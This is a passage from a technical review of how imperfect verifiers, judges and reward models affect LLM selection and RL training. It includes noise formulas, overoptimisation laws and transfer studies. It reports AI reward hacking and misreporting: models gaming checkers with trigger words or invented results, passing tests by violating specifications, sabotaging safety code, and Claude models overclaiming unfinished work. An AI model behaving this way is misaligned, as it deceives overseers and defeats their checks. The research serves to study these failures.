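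The second check can't help with a fault the verifier didn't report, because there is no report to examine. Running the verifier several times may catch a fault that it detects only some of the time, but the runs can all miss the same fault, as they did with the number theory error that OSVerify found.

### Agreement and confidence

The easiest signals to obtain come from the model that produced the answer. One can ask it the same question many times, take the most common answer, and use the share of attempts that agree as a measure of confidence. Agreement tracks correctness only when the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

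Suppose a model gets a mathematics question right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over 12 different values. In 100 attempts, the right answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong one about 5, so the most common answer is almost certain to be right even though most attempts are wrong.

Now suppose that 50% of attempts make the same mistake, such as misreading the question, and only 10% are scattered. A single attempt is still right 40% of the time, but a vote among 100 attempts is right only about 14% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 less than 0.1%. The wrong answer also gets 50% support, compared with 40% for the right answer in the earlier case. A rule that trusts any answer with at least 45% agreement would therefore accept the wrong answer here and reject the right answer in the earlier case.

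Arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, whereas misreadings and common misconceptions tend to produce the same one each time. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time. Voting is hard to apply to essays because no two attempts will match.

Another signal is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's fragments, so it falls as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 fragments at 99% each has a probability of 37%, and one of 300 has 5%, whether or not either is right. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them.

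A model can instead state how confident it is. People often assess such statements by calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful as a check. A model that states 60% confidence for each of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 600 answers are right. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that rewards based on confidence favour the mistakes a model is most sure of.

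### Asking a model to check itself

A model can also reread its answer and try to improve it. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 sequences in which one of three small models revised its own answer over ten rounds. The tasks were arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact for comparison.

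DeVilling measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next. Without the outside check, this "informational change" fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 by rounds six and seven. In the sequences with a check, it rose by 28% just after the check, from 0.148 to 0.190, close to where the unchecked sequences had started.

Chen and colleagues describe this as one check restoring progress, but the study measured changes in wording. A model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, and new information naturally leads to new text. Accuracy is more relevant, and without the check it stayed flat or fell slightly on arithmetic and programming. DeVilling doesn't report a matching gain in accuracy for the sequences with a check, so the evidence that self-critique stalled is stronger than the evidence that one check fixed it.

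Chen and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. In a study of nine models translating literature, revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. Self-checking is more useful when the requirement is explicit, such as a 200-word limit on a letter, which a short program could also check.

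### What makes a proxy usable

Anyone who wants to rely on a proxy has to measure its errors on outputs whose correctness is already known. Those outputs should resemble the ones it will be used to check and include unusual failures, such as blank answers. A single average can be misleading, as with Llama 3.3 70B's results, so it helps to report errors separately for each kind of task and fault.

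A more accurate judge may still bring little benefit. Xu and colleagues give a simple formula for choosing between two responses. If the responses differ in adequacy in a share q of cases, and a better judge raises the chance of picking the adequate one from p to p′, then:

gain in adequate answers = q × (p′ − p)

If 10% of pairs contain one adequate and one inadequate response, a judge that is right 90% of the time instead of 70% raises the share of adequate final answers by only 2 percentage points.

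The proxy's errors should also be independent of the producer's. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. Only 1% of wrong answers get past both if their errors are independent, but the figure stays at 10% if they accept the same ones. Using a model from a different developer may help, but models that learned from similar text can share misconceptions. The only way to tell is to count how often the judges accept the same wrong answers. A program that runs the code or looks up the source is more likely than another model to make different mistakes.

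Error rates can change whenever the producer, the judge or the tasks change, so a team has to keep measuring them after deployment. Each week, it could send a random sample of accepted outputs to a stronger check, such as an expert with enough time. If the expert finds 6 wrong answers among 200, about 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. Checking a smaller sample of rejected outputs would show whether the proxy is rejecting good ones.

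The team should examine the highest-scoring outputs separately, because strong selection can favour a rare kind of output that the proxy scores too highly. A weekly random sample could easily miss it. In the experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, reading a few of the responses that earned full marks would have shown that they were empty.

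## Training on a reward: what optimisation does to an imperfect check

Training on a check, unlike using it to choose the best of many outputs, changes the model, so the check's mistakes affect which outputs it later has to evaluate.

### One step of RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats one simple step. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20 eight times and is right twice. The checker gives those two answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, then compares each answer with its group:

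advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, including the reasoning, the layout and any stock phrases, whether or not it helped.

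If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the step. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks for them. Several wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

The same formula applies when the checker makes a mistake. If it also accepts one of the wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.3, the same as the two right ones. If it instead rejects one of the right answers, that answer gets about −0.4, the same as the wrong ones. The effect over thousands of steps depends on whether such mistakes cancel out.

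### Errors that fall at random

Suppose the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer then earns the false-accept rate a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b, where b is the false-reject rate. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the average reward for an answer is a plus its true reward multiplied by 1 − a − b. Every answer receives the same a, so subtracting the group average removes it. With a = 5% and b = 10%, right answers earn on average 0.85 more than wrong ones instead of 1 more, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. When a + b = 1, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and the reward carries no information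 about which are right. When a + b is above 1, training favours wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and points out that real errors can depend on an answer's content, which breaks the formula's main assumption.

Under that assumption, a model can learn from verdicts that are too unreliable for picking an answer. If only 1% of the model's answers are right, most of the answers this checker accepts are wrong. But a right answer has a 90% chance of a reward, compared with 5% for a wrong one, so right answers still become more likely over many attempts.

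Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the formula by training a small Qwen model on 10,239 programming problems and flipping test verdicts at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model learned when a + b was below 1, learned nothing at 1, and collapsed above it. The type of error also mattered. At a + b = 0.7, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% when verdicts were accurate.

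Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, and by Gupta and Joshi's account a Qwen model still rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With accurate rewards it reached 76%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that in programming experiments, scores late in training stayed within about 1 percentage point of normal at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The paper cautions that its confidence intervals allow larger losses.

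Errors in the answer key are a harder test because they reward the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most results stayed close to normal. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, while Llama's results got worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang (2026) found steadier damage, from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong. They also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels they had collected were correct, so such experiments can easily overstate how much error a model tolerates.

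### When one kind of wrong answer keeps passing

Real checkers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes an audit that tested mathematics checkers on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

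A small example shows why such patterns matter. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are ordinary wrong answers, and 1% are wrong answers with a feature that the checker always mistakes for success. The checker also accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones. Its false-accept rate is only 3.4% and its false-reject rate is 10%. These add up to far less than 1, so the formula for random errors predicts steady progress.

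In an idealised model of training, each kind of answer grows according to how often it passes:

share after training is proportional to starting share × e^(t × pass rate)

Here t measures how much optimisation has taken place, and the three shares always add up to 100%.

| t | Right | Ordinary wrong | Wrong but always accepted | All outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
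| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| 2 | 70% | 28% | 3% | 66% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 88% | 67% |
| 20 | 80% | Under 0.1% | 20% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 35% | Under 0.1% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 7% | Under 0.1% | 93% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

At first, right answers replace ordinary wrong ones. When few ordinary wrong answers are left, the model can raise its pass rate only by replacing right answers, which pass 90% of the time, with wrong answers that always pass. The reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would not notice the problem. The checker never changes, but its false-accept rate rises from 3% to almost 100% because the model stops producing the wrong answers that the checker can catch.

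False rejects cause much of the harm here because they give the always-accepted wrong answers an advantage over right ones. If the checker also accepted every right answer, right answers would still outnumber these wrong ones by 30 to 1, and accuracy would level off at about 97%. With that same checker, if the wrong answers had started out four times as common as right ones, they would end up as 80% of the output. An answer that the model never produces cannot become more common, however highly the checker would reward it.

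Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed similar patterns in real training. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could always compute, and built particular mistakes into the checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and reached nearly their usual accuracy. When it accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped.

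Gupta and Joshi also had the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. With "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a word that triggered acceptance only half the time.

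Training collapsed with a checker whose errors were lopsided around the right answer, but only plateaued with one whose errors were symmetric, even though the symmetric checker had a higher error rate. A team that compared the two by error rate would therefore choose the worse one. A likely reason for the difference is that the right answer lies in the middle of a symmetric range, so aiming for the middle still helps, whereas a lopsided range draws the model away from the right answer.

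Chance can decide whether a model finds such a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs against the same language model judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs, while the other five did not collapse. Some false accepts are hard to exploit in training. In one programming experiment, leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests, and the problem did not grow over 800 steps.

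A model's agreement with itself can fail in the same way when it is used as the reward. In one set of experiments, the most common answer in each group of the model's answers served as the answer key. This key was right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the key even when it was wrong, and so correctly earned no reward. Longer training removed this protection in a run from another study, where the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. The reward kept rising over those steps as the model more often agreed with itself on wrong answers.

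### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known and errors are random, a simple correction makes the reward accurate on average:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the check accepts 10% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 20% of right ones (b), the corrected reward is about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers then earn exactly 1 on average, and wrong answers exactly 0. The correction has to come after rewards are normalised within each group, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel it.

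Cai and colleagues tested this correction and another that needs only the false-reject rate, which they estimated by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. Training a small Qwen mathematics model with an ordinary rule-based checker raised its average score on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 31.6%. With the second correction, the score rose to 33.7%, and with the small language model as the only judge, it rose to 27.0%. For a small Llama model, training with that judge alone lowered the score from 12.6% to 8.7%.

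They also made the false-reject rate depend on the answer's format, with 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and a false-accept rate of 20%. Even for the worse formats, the two error rates (a + b) summed to only 0.65, but uncorrected training lowered the Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Both corrections brought it above 31%.

No study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested these corrections against false accepts that a model can learn to produce, and there is little reason to expect the corrections to work there. In the three-answer example, the correction would change the size of the rewards, but the always-accepted answers would still get the highest reward.

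A better check can help with such errors, but the weakness may return. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on the inputs that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false accepts in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search then found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues switched to an accurate checker at intervals. When they used it every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took an accurate check every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. For most tasks that people cannot easily check, that many accurate verdicts would be far too expensive.

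A better judge also cannot fix a poor specification. In a study of medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. But when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

### Learned rewards: quality rises, then falls

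A reward model gives a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, so training can keep raising the score long after the responses have stopped improving. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as the score rises.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality, because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive. The study used the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by taking the highest-scoring of n responses, and tracked the gold score.

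To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original:

KL = average of log(new probability / original probability), taken over the new model's outputs

A KL of zero means that the two models behave identically. Choosing the best of n responses gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL, these formulas describe the change in the gold score R:

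best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality under best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per request, and falls back to its starting level at d = 5, which would take roughly 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d because each step builds on the last.

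Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then real improvement, so quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

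*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that learn directly from preferences without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how the number of comparisons affects the highest quality that optimisation can reach. Their theory predicts that, for M comparisons and a KL limit of K:

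best attainable gain grows roughly as √(the smaller of log M and K)

Extra optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, after which the data limits further gains. The experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a range over which √log M rises by only about 40%. The predicted curve fitted the results closely, but for the smallest proxies log M fitted almost as well as √log M. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a model, so they do not show that reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

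The most direct way to limit the fall is to stop training early. Developers also often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on true quality as stopping sooner, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. In the three-answer example, if the penalty is 1/t times the KL, the model that maximises the penalised reward is the one in the table's row for that t. Its accuracy is 92% when the multiplier 1/t is 0.2, and 35% when it is 0.025. Choosing the right multiplier requires an independent measure of quality, such as regular expert review.

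Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and train the proxy on the responses the model now produces. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final quality if the constants stay the same from round to round. Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, according to research cited by Aouad and colleagues.

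These curves don't include the errors people make when they judge responses, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from their models, which could not manipulate the proxy deliberately, to more capable models that could.

### Reward hacking in capable models

Lambert writes that most RLVR setups do not use a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in domains such as mathematics and code. This may hold when the check compares a number with an answer key, but it applies less well to newer tasks in which a model works inside a software environment and may be able to affect how its work is tested.

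*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how often models pass tests by violating the specification. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description, so a model that follows the description must fail. Several leading models of the time often passed, and the rate depended on the instructions and on how much access the model had to the tests. A pass does not necessarily involve bad faith, since a programmer who finds such a contradiction might guess that the description is out of date. But someone who saw only the test results would count all the passes as successes.

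Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task, although models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for weaknesses. This checking costs money, but training on a bad task does too. Most tasks cost $200–2,000 to build, and one company estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task.

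Hacking can also pass from one model to another. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained six models on examples of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the quality of their real work collapsed. Removing the examples that had not truly solved the task prevented this. The other four models hacked little or not at all, so the examples made hacking easier to learn but not inevitable.

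Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating could succeed. In other kinds of tests, the model that had learned to cheat also behaved worse in ways it hadn't been trained to, such as sabotaging code for AI safety research and cooperating with malicious requests.

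Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating also prevented the other misbehaviour, and more varied safety training reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks did not stop it from learning to cheat, but did stop the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour, perhaps because the model had not learned it as rule-breaking. This remedy leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model's solutions are no more reliable than before. Giving the model information about cheating made the behaviour easier to find, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce it.

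### Improvement under random rewards

A model can improve during training even when the verifier cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A reward that ignores the answer accepts right and wrong ones equally often, so a + b = 1 and it carries no information about which answers are right. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

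Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how much one training step can change the probability of a piece of text. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, which tends to help this model with mathematics.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the result and that stronger models from other families also improve with random rewards. The studies used different instructions, models and settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

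A training run with random rewards is therefore a useful comparison for any new verifier. In the Qwen experiment, only the 7.7-point difference between training with correct rewards and training with random rewards is good evidence that the verifier's information helped. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one family of models and using benchmarks that appeared after the model's training data was collected.

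This weakens some of the evidence that training tolerates noisy verifiers. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some of the apparent tolerance may come from abilities those models already had. This objection applies less to the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, because they used computer-generated sums and trained an OLMo model as well as a Qwen one.

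## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

A developer can train a model on huge numbers of arithmetic and programming problems that a computer can grade, then sell it for legal analysis, research planning and business advice. The model's performance on those tasks depends partly on how well its training carries over to them.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes two ways developers could get past the shortage of reliable rewards. They could find ways to grade more kinds of work automatically, or training on the work they can already grade could transfer, improving performance on the rest. Toner also points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. For example, it can take a laboratory experiment to find out whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance.

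Ability and honesty may not carry over together. Suppose someone asks a model trained on programming whether a biology result will replicate. The training may have made the model better at recognising weak experiments, but it may still not mention the weaknesses or admit to guessing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which depends on whether an answer is true, from honesty, which depends on whether it matches the system's own best guess. An honest system still makes mistakes when it lacks information or ability, while a dishonest one can use any ability it gains to make poor work look good.

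### Harder problems in the same subject

The simplest kind of transfer is from easy to hard problems of the same type. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3. For levels 4 and 5, training could use the questions but not the answers.

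"Easy-to-Hard Generalization" predicts that a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems will carry over to harder ones better than a model trained to solve them, since judging a solution is often easier than finding one. To test this, a reward model was trained on labelled solutions to easy problems and used to score attempts at problems from all five difficulty levels. When the reward model helped choose among 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right, compared with 46.0% for a plain majority vote over 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model could also do better than training on the final answers to problems from every level.

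These scores are out of date, and a model with 4 billion parameters can now get about 80% on the same test. The experiment also covers only a small step, because level 3 and level 5 problems both have short final answers. It shows that a learned judge can remain useful on harder problems, but doesn't show whether it would be useful on a different kind of work.

### The dispute over olympiad proofs

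The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to take a larger step beyond easily checked tasks. It was a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which graders cannot check against an answer key. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said such proofs are hard to verify because they run to several pages and take experts hours to grade.

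A critic replied that proofs have an exact standard, since in principle one can translate them into a formal language and run a proof checker. Training might therefore have produced something like an internal proof checker, which wouldn't help with work that lacks such a standard. Specialised systems had also done well on olympiad problems, so success didn't require general ability. The critic cared more about how models act over long periods in real conditions, which an olympiad doesn't test.

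One defender of the label "hard to verify" thought it reasonable for tasks that are much harder to check than comparing two numbers. OpenAI's models had long been far better at problems with numerical answers than at proofs, so doing well on proofs was a change. But the defender had no strong view on whether the method would extend to other work that experts can check in a few hours.

Much of this disagreement is about which cause of difficulty in checking work matters. Grading a proof takes expert time, but experts rarely disagree about the grade and don't have to wait years to give it. The olympiad result is good evidence that developers can overcome the demand for expert time, but weak evidence about work whose quality experts dispute. The result may not show transfer, either. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model on graded proofs, and if it did, it extended grading to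 a new kind of task. The research mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 is far harder, but it doesn't resolve the dispute because those results are also proofs.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Several studies have measured whether reinforcement learning in one subject helps in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved on other tasks, while models that learned by imitating worked solutions did not. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved a model's algebra by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games.

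Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*, which tested 18 models on 16 benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One coding model gained 30 points on code but lost 23 in other subjects.

Because those 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics improved results in code and vice versa, but neither carried over to law, finance or medicine. Training on a mixture of other subjects did help with mathematics and code.

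All of these benchmarks, including the legal and medical ones, have answer keys. The results therefore show that gains don't always carry over from one subject to another, but not whether this happens because some tasks are harder to check. The researcher Jacob Pfau separates these two questions in an online discussion. He guesses, without offering measurements, that for closely related tasks, training on the checkable one takes 3 to 10 times as many examples as training directly on the other. His example is a model that trains on olympiad problems and then has to judge which of two proofs is clearer.

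Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to testing the effect of checkability. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 5,000 requests, and varied the type of request separately from the source of the reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests and measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response over a reference response.

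| Training requests | Source of reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answers checked by a small model | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
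| Open-ended conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer key produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that came from training directly on conversation. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. The model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

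The early part of this gain may be easy to get because the starting model had no training as an assistant. Almost any reinforcement learning that teaches it to give a clear, complete answer could raise its score. It is unclear how much of the gain depended on the answer key, because none of the eight main runs used random rewards, which had greatly improved an older Qwen model's mathematics. The scores also measure a judge's preferences, which gives an advantage to a model trained with a reward model built from people's preferences.

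### Ability without faithful reporting

Outside benchmarks, agents that are good at engineering often do poorly at independent work. In one case, research agents did all the programming for two papers that experts then rejected. Scale AI's 2026 talk *New Frontier of AI* attributes such differences to "verification asymmetry". It reports that agents could automate only about 2.5% of a set of real freelance jobs. Scale AI has an interest in this explanation because it develops training environments for such work. Freelance jobs also differ from benchmark problems in length and in the tools they need. In a separate test with images, the company traced 70–80% of agents' failures to perception, which has little to do with how easy the answers are to check.

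*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, describes its author's experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. The models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and declared unfinished work complete, mostly on tasks that a program could not easily check.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the model said it had not.

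The model could therefore identify the problem but hadn't reported it. The author calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training and involves no deliberate plan to deceive. Reviews by a second model helped, but runs that cheated and exaggerated could get better reviews than runs that had achieved more.

A LessWrong comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives the argument behind this suspicion. Training can favour one behaviour over another only if the grader can tell them apart. When a grader can't distinguish success from the appearance of success, both earn the same reward, and the appearance usually takes less effort. Equal rewards alone don't push a model either way, so the argument also requires that extra effort be a disadvantage in training, for example because of a penalty on long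 answers or a greater risk of visible failure.

If this explanation is right, the failure of honesty to carry over from mathematics is only part of the problem. Developers also train models on hard-to-check tasks with weaker graders, and that training may directly make the models dishonest. Adding more mathematics problems would not necessarily fix this.

The post describes one person's experience with one company's models, on tasks near the limit of the models' abilities. Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so some apparent dishonesty may be incompetence. In the comments, an employee of an AI company objected that current models do not scheme or pursue power, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Another commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of these behaviours for Opus 4.7. The author gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within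 a year on similarly demanding tasks, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But the author thought it very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and programs can't help with checking.

*K-Bench* (2026) provides broader evidence from real requests scientists made to AI agents. Depending on the model, between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments found overclaiming, and the rate did not follow overall quality. GPT-5.6 Luna overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores differed by only 0.16 points. Such a large difference in overclaiming would be surprising if more skilled models were automatically more honest.

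Some dishonesty about hard tasks is easy to detect. A scientist may need months to check an analysis, but a program can quickly confirm whether the agent opened the source it cites or produced the file it describes. Rewarding agents for reporting their actions accurately could reduce overclaiming about those actions. This honesty may or may not carry over to what agents say about the quality of their reasoning.

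Models' present weakness at research doesn't prove a lasting barrier. In the small August 2026 test, 12 models each had three attempts at reproducing the debate experiment in which a judge sees six pixels of a digit, and a grader checked the attempts against a list of 14 requirements. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. Code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but could contain errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

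Models may be improving in the same way at research tasks they still fail. However, someone could have written the 14 requirements for this task in 2023, because there was a published experiment to compare attempts with. Better models won't supply a list of requirements for a question if experts cannot agree on what a good answer would contain.

### Testing transfer with the answers withheld

Researchers can't directly measure how well a model does on tasks that nobody can check, so they test it on tasks whose answers they know and keep those answers out of training.

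For example, researchers could collect published findings that other teams have since tried to replicate, and ask models to predict the results. They would train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, and another directly on the outcomes of some of the replications. Both copies, and the original model, would then make predictions about the remaining findings. Suppose the original is right 60% of the time, the copy trained on mathematics and code 66%, and the directly trained copy 72%. Then:

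share of the gain that carries over = (66 − 60) / (72 − 60) = 50%

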